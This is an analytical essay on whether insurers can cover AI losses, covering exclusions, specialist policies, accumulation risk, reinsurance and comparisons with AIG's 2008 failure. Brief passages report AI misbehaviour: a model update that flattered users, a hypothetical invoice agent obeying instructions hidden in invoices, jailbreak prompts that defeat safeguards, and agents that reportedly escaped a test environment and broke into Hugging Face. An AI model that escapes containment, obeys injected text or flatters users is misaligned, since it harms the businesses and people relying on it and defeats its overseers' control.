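Standard insurance exclusions for generative AI took effect in the United States on 1 January 2026. The Insurance Services Office, which writes policy wording for much of the industry, wrote them for general liability policies. These policies pay when a business injures someone, damages property or commits certain other wrongs, such as defamation. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes three forms of the exclusion. The broadest excludes all three kinds of claim if they arise from generative AI. Another excludes only claims for defamation and similar wrongs, and the third excludes injury and damage caused by a company's products or finished work.

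These forms are optional, and insurers often need regulators' approval to use them. By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of large insurers' requests to exclude AI damage, according to a press report that CSIS cites. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026.

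These figures show what insurers are allowed to do, and insurers have so far done less than that. Bloomberg Law calls the rollout so far limited. AIG, for example, has the right to use the standard exclusions but has said it has no current plans to do so. The number of filings also doesn't show how many customers have lost cover.

Some insurers have proposed much broader wording. W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Suppose a customer slips on a shop's wet floor and her lawyer alleges that an AI system scheduled the cleaning badly. Under this wording, the insurer could try to refuse the claim even if the shop never used such a system.

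Brokers, who buy insurance for businesses, have objected to AI exclusions. Marsh, the largest broker, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to buy from other insurers if one did so. Its chief executive, John Doyle, said in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh has a commercial interest in broad cover, but it also directs a lot of business to insurers, which may help explain why they have been slow to use their new exclusions. The Insurance Services Office is considering further optional exclusions, including for AI agents.

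Coverage looks worse in a chart from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank. The chart compares 14 kinds of AI loss with eight kinds of policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. This overstates the problem, because a business needs only one policy to cover each loss. If its general liability policy covers a broken leg, its cyber policy doesn't need to. But CSIS notes that some AI losses aren't covered by any of the eight kinds of policy.

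### Policies written for AI

A few insurers sell affirmative cover, which names AI losses, defines them and charges for them. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that insurers emphasise different risks:

| Insurer | Main emphasis of its AI cover |
|---|---|
| Munich Re | Models that perform worse than promised or decline over time |
| Armilla and parts of Lloyd's | False output and wider AI liability |
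| Tokio Marine Kiln and CFC | Intellectual property claims and technology companies' errors |
| Apollo ibott | Liability for autonomous systems |
| Coalition | Deepfakes and AI-assisted cyberattacks |

The comparison relies on insurers' public statements, including marketing, so it may exaggerate what they would pay. According to Bloomberg Law, some policies cover only a listed model that the customer uses for a declared purpose. Others exclude systems whose workings the customer cannot explain, which could rule out most large AI models.

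The amounts are small as well. Munich Re covers errors by AI models for up to 50 million dollars per policy. CSIS puts the most that specialist insurers offer at 25 to 50 million per customer. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers also exclude large outages at the companies that supply the underlying models. This protects insurers from an event that could hit many customers at once, but leaves those customers to bear the loss.

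### What the largest developers can buy

OpenAI has reportedly bought cover of up to 300 million dollars for new AI risks. Its competitor Anthropic agreed to pay five times that, 1.5 billion dollars, to settle a single copyright case. Anthropic is reportedly using some of its own money for the settlement, though Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) says it is unclear how much.

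Insurers that specialise in AI estimate that the biggest AI companies could face liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. Even $10 billion would be 33 times OpenAI's reported cover. George Lewin-Smith, who runs one of these insurers, Testudo, said developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

Lewin-Smith has a product to sell, and potential liabilities are not the same as the damages courts will award. But Anthropic gave investors a similar warning when it filed to go public in October 2026, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. It said that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have enough capacity for a catastrophic AI incident. Companies tend to list every conceivable risk in such filings, partly to protect themselves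 from lawsuits, so we can't infer from the warning how likely such an incident is.

The gap exists partly because the possible claims vary widely. A false answer from its chatbot cost Air Canada C$812, while a solar company has sued Google for about US$110 million over false statements in Google's AI search results. Other plaintiffs are suing developers over deaths. American law largely protected earlier internet companies from liability for what their users posted, but it may not protect AI companies to the same extent, because their own systems help produce the content.

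Insurers are also reluctant to commit much capital to a risk that could affect many customers at once. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said insurers cannot afford an AI provider's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent company. A captive can set money aside and may buy reinsurance, but any loss that isn't reinsured stays with the company that caused it.

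Developers can also leave much of the loss with their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A customer that pays $200,000 a year and loses $5 million because of a faulty model could recover at most $200,000 from OpenAI. The customer, and perhaps its insurers, would bear the other $4.8 million. Several developers make an exception and cover their customers against intellectual property claims. For most other losses, an error at one developer could lead thousands of customers to file claims with their own insurers.

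### Three ways in which claims can arrive together

Trout and colleagues describe three forms of accumulation risk. The simplest is a single point of failure, where many customers depend on one supplier. According to their report, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google provide the models behind more than 80 percent of AI deployments.

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 business customers, and in an ordinary year 1 percent of them make an AI claim averaging $200,000. The insurer pays 100 claims, or $20 million. If 80 percent of the customers are split evenly among the three providers, each provider serves about 2,670 of them. If a faulty update from one provider led to claims from one in five of its customers, the insurer would face about 530 claims costing $107 million, more than it pays for AI claims in five ordinary years. Policy limits would cap the size of each claim but would not reduce the number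 of claims.

In 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later after users complained that the model flattered them and reinforced delusions. A failure elsewhere in the supply chain could also affect many customers at once. Three companies supply about 60 percent of the cloud computing on which AI agents run, and researchers found that a flaw in AI agents from Salesforce, a business software company, could have exposed customer data at every business using them.

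The 80 percent figure describes the whole market, and an individual insurer's policies may be more or less concentrated. Trout and colleagues say that nobody systematically tracks how many deployed agents depend on the same three providers. An insurer that doesn't know which models its customers use cannot do the calculation above for its own policies.

The second form is a shared trigger, which can affect customers who have no supplier in common. Suppose an appeals court rules that a company must honour any promise its AI agent makes. Claims could rise at every insurer whose customers use such agents, whichever model they run on. Unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring parts of the American liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s.

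A single technical flaw can also trigger many claims at once. Researchers have found prompts that defeat the safeguards of many developers' models, and flaws in a widely used protocol that connects agents to other software. Insuring customers of different AI providers would not protect an insurer from either. So far researchers have only demonstrated these attacks, and none has caused a major loss.

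Interactions among agents could cause losses even if no single agent was faulty. For example, a retailer's purchasing agent might treat a supplier's price increase as a sign of shortage and order extra stock. The supplier's pricing agent might treat the large order as a sign of strong demand and raise the price again, which leads other retailers' agents to order more. When the price falls, all the retailers are left with stock they overpaid for. Trout and colleagues compare such loops to the forced sales of 2008.

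An early example involved Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users persuaded it to adopt an evil persona and posted its replies online. The chatbot then found those posts through its search engine, which made the persona easier to bring out. The episode caused no large loss, and the evidence for this form of accumulation is the weakest of the three. By the report's estimate, at most fifty people in the world study such failures full-time.

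Other researchers classify these risks differently, so insurers don't yet have one agreed list of events against which to add up their exposure. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies five mechanisms by which AI could cause accumulation losses across different lines of insurance. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, written by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum for the risk-modelling company CyberCube, uses six families of events. Leung and colleagues argue that most AI threats are new forms of familiar insurance problems, and that the only new problem is dependence on a few model providers.

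### One faulty update, followed to the reinsurers

A software company sells 3,000 businesses an AI agent that checks and pays invoices. The agent runs on a large provider's model. After the provider updates the model, the agent sometimes obeys instructions hidden in the text of an invoice. Criminals discover this and use it to get into the systems of 2,000 businesses, where they copy and damage records.

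The businesses first claim on their cyber policies for lost income and the cost of restoring data. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the British law firm Stewarts, explains that such policies typically cover unauthorised access whether the attacker is a person or a machine. But insurers might dispute whether a hidden instruction counts as unauthorised access if the business had allowed the agent to read invoices. If the agent also sent money to the criminals, a business might need separate crime insurance to recover it, and most businesses don't have any.

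Some of the businesses are accountancy firms that used the agent for their clients. The clients sue, and 300 firms claim on their professional liability policies, which cover mistakes in their work. These policies generally require an alleged wrongful act, so the clients argue that the firms should have checked the agent's payments.

The share prices of the software company and some of its larger customers fall. Shareholders sue the executives of 20 companies for exaggerating how well the companies controlled their AI systems. The executives claim on directors' and officers' policies, which cover them against such suits. The insurer Allianz Commercial is already handling claims over allegedly misleading statements about AI.

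The amounts below are invented, but cyber insurers really do pass about half of their premiums to reinsurers. The other two shares are assumptions.

| Type of policy | Claims | Average claim | Total cost | Reinsurers' share | Reinsurers pay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cyber | 2,000 | $150,000 | $300 million | 50% | $150 million |
| Professional liability | 300 | $1 million | $300 million | 30% | $90 million |
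| Directors and officers | 20 | $10 million | $200 million | 30% | $60 million |
| Total | 2,320 | | $800 million | | $300 million |

Each insurer may see only a bad month in its own line of business. But a reinsurer that covers all three lines has to pay a share of every claim, even if it had expected cyber losses and shareholder suits to come in different years.

Other reinsurance contracts pay only when one event costs more than a set amount. Suppose a single insurer had sold all 2,000 cyber policies and had reinsurance for losses above 10 million dollars per event. If the contract treats the faulty update as one event, the insurer pays 10 million and the reinsurer pays 290 million. If it treats every break-in as a separate event, none of them reaches 10 million and the insurer pays the full 300 million. Trout and colleagues suggest that contracts should specify when many AI losses count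 as a single event.

An exclusion for failures at model providers might spare insurers these claims, but they would have to show that the update caused the losses. The software company might instead have set up its agent carelessly, or the customers might have given it too much access. Without detailed records of what the agent did, an insurer may not be able to tell what caused the losses.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stewarts thinks an ordinary cyber policy could cover the victim of such an attack. The company operating the agents is in a weaker position, because its cyber policy may not cover attacks on others and professional liability policies generally require an alleged wrongful act. Hugging Face said it had contained the breach, and the incident did not lead to thousands of claims.

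### What has happened so far and what is still a scenario

Confirmed AI losses are modest. Allianz Commercial is tracking claims worth millions of euros, including some for vehicle accidents caused by allegedly faulty AI safety systems. It thinks such cases could cost the industry about 100 million dollars, and AI would not yet rank among commercial insurers' top 20 causes of loss, according to IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026). Allianz believes actual losses are higher because insurers may record an AI loss as an ordinary cyber or product liability claim.

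Reported AI incidents in one database rose from 179 in 2023 to 453 in 2025. But Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, warns that such counts also reflect more reporting and wider use of AI, and that insurers should not treat them as estimates of losses (his study is summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*). RAND found that misinformation dominated the incidents while lawsuits concentrated on intellectual property, so the most common incidents are not necessarily the ones that lead to claims.

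AI incidents may be falling relative to use. Trout and colleagues report that incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while use grew about 4.5-fold each year. That implies incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent over the two years. The researchers consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions and think the worst individual incidents are becoming more serious.

The best evidence about a large shared failure comes from ordinary software. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers worldwide. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the total American loss was in the tens of billions of dollars, and that insurance covers between 1 and 10 percent of all cyber losses. If that range applied to a loss of $20 billion, insurers would have paid between $200 million and $2 billion, though this is a rough inference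 and not a count of claims. Cyber insurers collect about $16 billion in premiums a year worldwide, so even the upper figure would have been a serious but manageable loss for the industry as a whole.

The very large figures for AI losses are scenarios. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to provide limited cover for AI catastrophes of up to about 50 billion dollars and almost none for larger ones. In their worst case, a disaster with 100 billion dollars of direct damage could cost the American economy several trillion dollars over five years, partly because insurers might withdraw cover afterwards. The direct damage alone would be about a thousand times the industry losses that Allianz expects from its current cases. The report also urges modelling companies to build formal AI scenarios, with estimates of the loss to expect once in 100 or 250 years. Until they do, there is little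 basis for saying whether to expect a 50-billion-dollar AI loss once in 30 years or once in 3,000.

### Are the warnings exaggerated?

A sceptic could point out that losses so far have been small and that several features of the technology make simultaneous failures less likely. The large providers each run several families of models with different weaknesses. Trout and colleagues say that most application developers keep a backup from another provider. Developers also replace much of their software every few months, so old flaws have less time to spread. In the earlier example, if half of the affected customers switched to a backup before being harmed, the number of claims would fall from about 530 to 265 and the cost from $107 million to about $53 million.

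Backups work best against failures that people notice. The computers that CrowdStrike's update crashed had obviously stopped working, but an AI agent can keep running while giving plausible but wrong answers, and a business has no reason to switch until someone checks them. A quick repair prevents further harm but does not undo a month of bad medical or financial advice. A backup from another provider does not help if a court ruling increases the liability of everyone who uses AI.

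The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, one source of these warnings, would benefit if more businesses wanted AI insurance, and it maintains one of the safety standards that insurers might adopt. Its report has more than 30 authors, including employees of other insurers, Aon, Anthropic and OpenAI, though not all of them endorse every claim. The company also has a reason not to exaggerate the danger, because it needs insurers and reinsurers to believe that they can cover AI profitably. The report argues that policies for a single business could reach billions of dollars by 2030.

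The short record of small losses is weaker evidence for the sceptics than it seems. Even if a failure that produced thousands of claims had a one-in-20 chance of happening each year, insurers would have an 86 percent chance of going three years without one. AIG's mortgage swaps also had a good record until house prices fell. Insurers can use the claims so far to price everyday AI errors, but those claims are very little help in estimating how many customers would claim in the same week if a widely used model failed.

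## Could insurers of catastrophic AI losses spread them as AIG did?

An insurer can go bankrupt and hurt almost nobody except the people it owed money. AIG's collapse threatened many others because six conditions held at once:

| Condition | At AIG |
|---|---|
| One event affects many contracts | A national fall in house prices hit 125 large contracts together |
| Promises exceed the capital behind them | Swaps on 527 billion dollars of debt relied on 95.8 billion of group equity, much of it inside the insurance companies |
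| Cash falls due before losses are final | AIG had posted 22.4 billion dollars of collateral before it recorded its first credit loss on the swaps |
| Creditors can run | Firms that had borrowed AIG's bonds asked for 24 billion dollars back in less than three weeks |
| Others rely on the promise and cannot replace it | Banks would have lost their protection in a week when hardly anyone was selling more |
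| The insurer's assets fall in the same event | AIG had put about 65 percent of the bond borrowers' cash into mortgage and other asset-backed securities |

Simultaneous claims and too little capital are enough to bankrupt an insurer. Early demands for cash and the possibility of a run make it fail quickly, leaving no time to negotiate. How far the damage spreads depends on who relied on the insurer and what its assets are worth by then.

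Almost every insurer promises more in total than its capital could cover. The company that insured 10,000 houses had promised up to 2 billion dollars and was safe as long as the fires were independent. An insurer's safety depends on how much a single event could make it pay.

The table below applies the conditions to four kinds of AI cover. A captive insures the company that owns it, and a mutual is an insurer owned by its customers. An index-triggered contract pays a set sum when a measurement, such as the length of an outage, passes an agreed level.

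| Condition | Liability policies with limits | Silent cover | Captive or mutual owned by AI developers | Guarantees, swaps or index contracts that require collateral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One event affects many contracts | Yes, if customers share a model provider | Yes, across several types of policy | Yes, since members build similar systems | Yes |
| One event could cost more than the capital | Possible, but the insurer can add up its limits | Unknown, because few insurers have counted | Likely in a catastrophe | Likely, unless a rule requires enough capital |
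| Cash falls due before losses are final | Mostly no | Mostly no | Mostly no | Yes |
| Creditors can run | No | No | No, but members may fail to pay in | Yes, through collateral calls |
| Others rely on it and cannot replace it | Partly | Partly, often without knowing it | Yes | Yes |
| Assets fall in the same event | Partly | Partly | Yes, if it depends on its members' money | Yes, if the seller also owns AI debt |

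Only contracts that require collateral could meet all six conditions. Most AI insurance today is liability policies and silent cover, which don't meet the two conditions that made AIG's failure so sudden.

### Why most AI insurance could not fail like AIG

Suppose an insurer has 4 billion dollars of capital and has sold 5,000 policies with a limit of 2 million dollars each. A faulty model leads 1,000 customers to claim the full limit, so the insurer owes 2 billion dollars. Lawsuits take years, and if the payments are spread evenly over five, the insurer must pay 400 million dollars a year, which it can fund from new premiums and maturing bonds. A swap seller that had lost 2 billion dollars on paper might have to hand over the whole amount within days.

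The insurer would have to add its estimate of the claims to its reserves at once, so its capital would fall long before it paid them. A rating agency might downgrade it, but unlike AIG's downgrade, this would not increase what the insurer owed. Nervous customers could move to another insurer when their policies ran out, or cancel early and ask for part of the premium back, but they could not demand 2 million dollars each just because they had lost confidence.

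Acharya and Richardson argue that insurers can endanger the financial system, but they accept that traditional insurers' obligations are longer-term than those of banks and harder to run on. They also consider traditional insurance safe because the risks it covers are fairly independent of one another. The risks covered by AI insurance may not be, but an insurer whose claims all arrive together can still have years to pay them.

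Policy limits alone give insurers only weak protection. AIG's swaps also had a maximum loss, the notional, but it was far more than AIG could pay. Many American liability policies also pay for the customer's legal defence on top of the limit. The low level of current limits is a better reason to think insurers are protected. Specialist insurers offer at most 25 to 50 million dollars per customer, while AIG required special approval only for swaps above 250 million. If OpenAI used all of its reported 300 million dollars of cover, the payout would be very small relative to a large insurer's finances.

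Insurers can also leave the market much more easily than AIG could. Most business policies last a year, so an insurer that becomes worried can add an exclusion at the next renewal. It must still pay claims under the old policies, including some that customers have yet to make, but it stops taking on more of the risk. AIG still held its mortgage swaps two years after it decided to stop selling them.

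If insurers use their new exclusions widely, they will have little AI risk left to spread. An AI disaster would then bankrupt some of the companies that used or built the system and leave many victims unpaid, without much effect on insurers.

### Uncounted policies and shared reinsurers

The exclusions have so far removed only part of the risk. Aon estimates that more than 90 percent of insured AI risk is silent. If that held for an insurer that had knowingly sold 500 million dollars of AI cover, its total exposure would be more than 5 billion dollars. It would have charged for less than a tenth of this and would probably have set aside no capital for the rest. AIG's senior executives were in a similar position in July 2007, when they learned that the company's swaps could require it to post collateral.

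Unlike AIG, an insurer of catastrophic AI losses would probably have years to find the money. But it could still turn out to be insolvent, and so could other insurers that had made the same mistake, since they use similar policy wording and their customers depend on the same few model providers.

Reinsurance could connect these failures. Suppose ten insurers each have 600 million dollars of capital and face 1 billion dollars of AI claims. Each has reinsured half its risk, split equally between the same two reinsurers, so it expects to pay 500 million itself and survive. But one reinsurer must also pay everyone else's claims and can afford only 40 cents on the dollar. Each insurer then receives 150 million dollars less than it expected and has to pay 650 million itself, which makes all ten insolvent.

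This would be contagion in the strict sense, because the reinsurer's unpaid debts would bring down companies that could have paid their own share. But the numbers in this example were chosen to produce that result. Large reinsurers spread their business over many kinds of risk, and Harrington's evidence suggests that trouble at one insurer has rarely spread to others. Losses would also emerge slowly, giving some insurers time to raise capital. Regulators still have a reason to ask reinsurers for their total exposure across all types of policy, which no individual insurer can see.

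A mutual owned by AI developers has a different weakness, because the disaster it covers could also leave its members unable to pay. Trout and colleagues suggest that the leading developers could insure one another against catastrophes through a mutual, since ordinary insurers cannot provide most of the capacity. If five developers each promised to contribute 2 billion dollars after a disaster, the mutual would have 10 billion in pledges. But the developer that caused the disaster might be bankrupt, and the others could face lawsuits, new regulation and customers who no longer trusted AI. If two of them also failed to pay, the mutual would collect only 4 billion.

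This is another example of wrong-way risk. Cash that members had already paid in would be safer, as long as the mutual had not invested it in AI companies.

A captive owned by a single company is a simpler case, because the company still bears most of the loss. In *Data Centers Offer A Hyperscale Pool Of Insurable Risks*, S&P Global expects the largest data-centre owners to keep covering a significant share of their risks this way. If such a captive fails, its parent has usually already lost the money. Others suffer only if they had relied on the captive to pay them.

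### Contracts that could demand cash early

The closest current parallel to AIG's swaps involves the AI industry's debts rather than the harm its systems might do. Barclays has been asking insurers whether they would cover the risk of default on more than 10 billion dollars of loans for AI infrastructure, according to Claims Journal's *Barclays Turns to Insurers to Hedge Billions of Data Center Debt* (2026). The bank wants to pass on more than half the risk on some of the loans. This would free capital for further lending, and European banks bought most of AIG's swaps for the same reason.

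The talks were still exploratory in late October 2026. Unlike AIG's unregulated subsidiary, the sellers would be insurers with capital requirements. Nothing in the report suggests that they would have to post collateral if the loans fell in value. Banks have long bought this kind of insurance. If they can claim only after a borrower defaults, a fall in loan prices cannot cause a run on the insurers.

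Some insurers also seem to be keeping to their own limits. In a survey that the broker Willis Towers Watson published in May, several said they were "approaching sector limits or are already full on data center exposure". AIGFP had no such limit for housing as a whole, or none that stopped it. But if insurers are full and banks still want to pass on the risk, the banks may look for sellers who know less about it or hold less capital, and those sellers might agree to swaps with collateral terms.

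Index-triggered cover can also pay out quickly. Insurers are developing it for data-centre outages, which ordinary policies often do not cover unless there is physical damage. Hamish Ravindran of the broker Howden called outages "a huge uninsured gap" and said only three insurers had come close to a solution, according to The Business Times' *US$7 trillion data-centre boom is creating gaps in insurance cover within Apac*.

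If a power failure stopped 40 data centres for 12 hours, and each had a contract paying 50 million dollars for an outage of that length, the sellers would owe 2 billion dollars within days. That could strain a small insurer, but the sum would be final and everyone would have known the maximum in advance. The danger would be much greater if buyers could also demand collateral whenever an outage began to look more likely.

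For example, an insurer might sell 500 contracts that each pay 100 million dollars if an AI system causes a disaster of a defined kind. At first, the market prices each contract as though it had a 2 percent chance of paying, but after a near miss that rises to 20 percent. If the contracts require collateral for the full change in value, the insurer must post 18 million dollars on each, or 9 billion in total, even though no disaster has happened. If the insurer's credit rating then falls and buyers can demand more collateral, the insurer is in much the same position as AIG was.

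Catastrophe bonds use collateral without creating this problem. Investors put up all the money before any disaster, so nobody has to find cash during a crisis the way AIG did.

### When insurers withdraw after a disaster

Insurers can harm an economy without failing. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, they covered terrorism under ordinary property policies and greatly underestimated the risk. Afterwards they raised prices and began to exclude terrorism.

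The exclusions mattered because other contracts required the insurance. A developer who borrows money for an office tower usually agrees to keep the building insured. If no insurer will cover terrorism, the developer cannot comply, and the bank may refuse to lend the rest of the money. Aircraft financing contains similar conditions. Trout and colleagues write that the sudden loss of cover halted major construction projects and grounded commercial aviation until the government intervened. Congress later created a programme to share terrorism losses, and private insurers returned to the market.

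Their own figures suggest that the loss of insurance caused only part of the damage. They put the total cost of the attacks at about 150 billion dollars in 2026 money, including 42 billion for property and 14 billion for the lives lost. They attribute most of the total to a "fear factor" that changed how people spent, and do not estimate how much the loss of insurance added. The government had also closed American airspace for several days, and many travellers stayed away after it reopened. The episode shows that a lack of insurance can stop particular projects, but not that insurers caused the wider slump.

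Shipping provides two more examples. In 2012, the United States and its European allies cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports require this insurance, so Iran's exports fell sharply, according to CSIS, though other sanctions were also in force. In March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, insurers withdrew war-risk cover for the Strait of Hormuz, but missiles and mines would have kept many ships away anyway.

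CSIS warns that a lack of insurance could, in the worst case, bring the spread of AI to a "screeching halt". This could happen where customers, lenders or regulators insist on cover. Businesses routinely ask suppliers for proof of insurance, and a hospital might refuse to use a diagnostic system if the supplier could not prove it had insurance, just as a port turns away an uninsured tanker. But a customer who asks for proof of general liability cover may not check whether the policy excludes AI, and an office can usually use a chatbot to draft letters without anyone's permission.

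Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60 percent of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI for fear of errors. The survey does not show that insurance would have removed that fear. They also estimate that poor insurance could cost the American economy about 200 billion dollars of growth over a decade. Annual output is already about 30 trillion dollars, so this would slow growth slightly but would not be a crisis. The estimate comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, and depends on changing one number in an International Monetary Fund model.

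Standard AI exclusions caused no visible disruption when they became available in January 2026, but this is weak evidence that exclusions are harmless, because insurers have used few of them. A gradual change also gives businesses time to adjust contracts, set money aside or buy specialist cover. If all insurers excluded AI in the month after a disaster, a company could breach its loan agreements through no fault of its own.

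The withdrawal could also affect people who do not use AI. Acharya and Richardson cite research showing that insurers raise prices sharply after a catastrophe, even in markets it did not affect. Insurers have less capital after the catastrophe, so they charge more for all cover. Another study found that lending for vulnerable properties in California fell after the earthquakes of the 1990s. After a large AI loss, a dentist might therefore pay more for professional liability cover, or a builder might find it harder to borrow.

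A simultaneous withdrawal by insurers seems more likely than a run like AIG's, because it would only require them to change their minds about the risk at the same time. It would also be easier to reverse, because the companies would still exist and many would have enough capital to return once they understood the risk or the government agreed to share it.

### What insurers own

An AI disaster could also harm insurers through their investments. Trout and colleagues note that AI companies produced roughly three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns after ChatGPT's launch. If a serious accident destroyed confidence in the technology, these companies' shares and debt could lose value while insurers were setting money aside for claims.

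Shares are the smaller concern for life insurers. American life insurers held $245 billion of common stocks at the end of 2025, or 4 percent of their $6.1 trillion of assets (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). The median European insurer had 6 percent of its assets in shares, according to EIOPA (2026), the European Union's insurance supervisor. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) gives a figure of 13.6 percent for all American insurers, but this includes shares in companies in the insurer's own group.

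None of these figures separates AI companies from others. If half of an insurer's stocks were in companies that depended heavily on AI, and those stocks lost half their value, an insurer with 4 percent of its assets in stocks would lose 1 percent of its assets, and one with 13.6 percent would lose 3.4 percent. Social Europe's *After the AI Bubble Bursts* likewise finds little evidence that banks and insurers are heavily exposed to AI stocks.

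The article's greater concern is private credit, loans that investment funds and other non-banks negotiate directly with borrowers. Many data centre owners can't cover the cost of building from current income, so they borrow. Insurers provide a large part of the money, and some borrowers will default if demand for AI falls short. Axios' *The overlooked private credit risk is in life insurance* (2026) reports an estimate by researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago that American life insurers had 849 billion dollars in private credit in 2024, close to half the market. That would be about 15 percent of the insurers' assets.

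Insurers in the euro area are much less exposed. They have about 211 billion euros in private credit, or 2.3 percent of their assets, according to European Central Bank figures in Insurance Journal. The central bank thinks private credit alone is unlikely to threaten the area's financial stability. EIOPA (2026) also calls insurers' total exposure relatively limited but wants supervisors to watch for concentrations.

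Private credit includes loans to all kinds of businesses, so these sums are a poor measure of exposure to AI. The most specific official figure is for banks. *Euro zone banks' data centre exposure small but growing, ECB says*, by Canepa and Koranyi, reports that data centres account for 1.2 to 1.3 percent of euro-zone banks' lending and other exposure to companies, but a relatively large share of new lending. Supervisors do not appear to have published a comparable figure for insurers.

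An insurer may not know its own total exposure. *Insurance Themes*, by the asset manager Voya, points out that one insurer could own Meta's shares and bonds, lend to one of its data centres and finance its computer chips. Four investment teams might each think they had taken a modest risk. AIG had the same problem with housing, on a larger scale.

American insurance regulators have started reviewing data-centre investments through the NAIC's office for valuing securities. One question is whether insurers have a full picture of the credit risk they face as both underwriters and investors (PropertyCasualty360, 2026). In August 2026, the NAIC's summary of risks to the industry described private credit as significant (Debevoise, *NAIC 2026 Summer National Meeting*, 2026). Credit ratings matter because they set the capital charges, as they did for AIG's lending programme.

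Selling credit default swaps on companies that spend heavily on AI could get an insurer into trouble more directly. A measure of Meta's credit risk reached a record high in October 2026, according to Claims Journal, as investors worried about how much more the company would borrow. An insurer that had sold protection on Meta's debt might have had to post collateral then, even though Meta was paying its creditors on time. But there is no sign that insurers have sold such swaps on a scale close to AIG's, and American rules now make the business much more expensive than it was in 2005.

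No figure from a supervisor or central bank cited here connects insurers' AI investments with the AI claims the same companies might have to pay. The two risks may fall largely on different companies, because property and liability insurers would pay most AI claims, while life insurers own most of the private credit. A group that contains both kinds of insurer, as AIG did, could lose on both risks at once, but its companies would be legally separate. An AI slump could also occur without any accident, because customers bought less than investors expected, and it would then cause investment losses with few new liability claims.

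Forced sales could still spread such losses. Acharya and Richardson describe a study of American insurers from 2001 to 2005, which found that insurers closest to their regulatory limits were more likely to sell bonds after a downgrade. Prices fell and later recovered, which suggests that the sales had pushed them down. If rating agencies downgraded many data-centre debts at once, insurers might sell at the same time and reduce the value of the debt that other insurers still held. Privately negotiated loans would be harder to sell than bonds.

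### A disaster that costs 100 billion dollars

In a hypothetical attack, criminals take control of a widely used AI agent and disrupt factories, hospitals and payments for several weeks, causing 100 billion dollars in direct losses. Insurers cover 10 percent of this, the top of the range that Trout and colleagues cite for cyber losses, and so pay 10 billion dollars.

This section assumes that American property and liability insurers have roughly 1 trillion dollars of capital in total. The table also shows what would happen if insurers with only a tenth of that capital had sold all the relevant policies.

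| Share of the loss that is insured | Insurers pay | Share of the whole industry's capital | Share of capital if a tenth of the industry pays | Loss left with others |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | $1 billion | 0.1% | 1% | $99 billion |
| 10% | $10 billion | 1% | 10% | $90 billion |
| 50% | $50 billion | 5% | 50% | $50 billion |

At 10 percent, the claims would hurt some companies but be minor for the industry. They would be less than a quarter of the value, in today's money, of the property destroyed in the September 2001 attacks, and a tenth of what AIG alone lost in 2008.

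European insurers also have a reasonable margin. The median non-life insurer had 214 percent of its required capital, according to EIOPA (2025), and the requirement is meant to cover a loss expected once in 200 years. For every 100 euros required, that insurer could lose 114 and still meet the requirement. But we can't tell from a median how much capital the weakest insurers have, and an insurer with a lot of silent AI cover probably left it out when estimating its worst year.

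A fall in the markets might cost insurers more than the AI claims. Suppose the American insurers in the example had 2 trillion dollars of investments, with 13.6 percent in shares, and that shares fell by 30 percent after the disaster. They would lose about 82 billion dollars, eight times what they paid in claims. The combined loss of 92 billion would be only about 9 percent of their capital. This calculation probably overstates the loss on shares, because the 13.6 percent includes shares in companies within the insurers' own groups, but it leaves out any loss on data-centre debt.

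This scenario would resemble September 2008 only if insurers covered much more of the loss than they do now, a few companies held most of the policies, and their contracts made them pay immediately. If companies with one-tenth of the industry's capital faced 50 billion dollars of claims, several could fail. But if the claims took five years to settle, regulators could take control of those companies and pay customers gradually, although state guaranty funds do not cover every kind of business loss in full.

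At the lower share, businesses, patients, banks and the developer would bear the 90 billion dollars that insurers do not pay. Some businesses would fail and default on their loans, which could also damage the financial system. That damage would result from a lack of insurance, so even a well-capitalised insurer would not have helped if it had covered none of the losses.

In a much larger disaster, limits and exclusions would protect insurers but leave almost all losses unpaid. Suppose direct losses reached $2 trillion and the applicable policies had combined limits of $50 billion. Insurers would pay 2.5 cents for each dollar lost. If losses doubled to $4 trillion, insurers would still pay $50 billion. The developer might have valuable assets before the disaster, but lawsuits would quickly exhaust them, and its shares might become worthless. Silent cover could increase what insurers owed,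 perhaps enough to bankrupt some of them, but they could not pay out more than they had.

A disaster of that size would very likely also cause a financial crisis, because wrecked businesses cannot repay their banks. Rescuing insurers would do little about that crisis. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that no institution can insure some possible harms, such as human extinction. In a disaster short of extinction, most survivors would have a valid claim that nobody could pay in full. At 2.5 cents on the dollar, a family business that had lost $10 million would receive $250,000.

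## What capital and rules would an insurer of catastrophic AI losses need?

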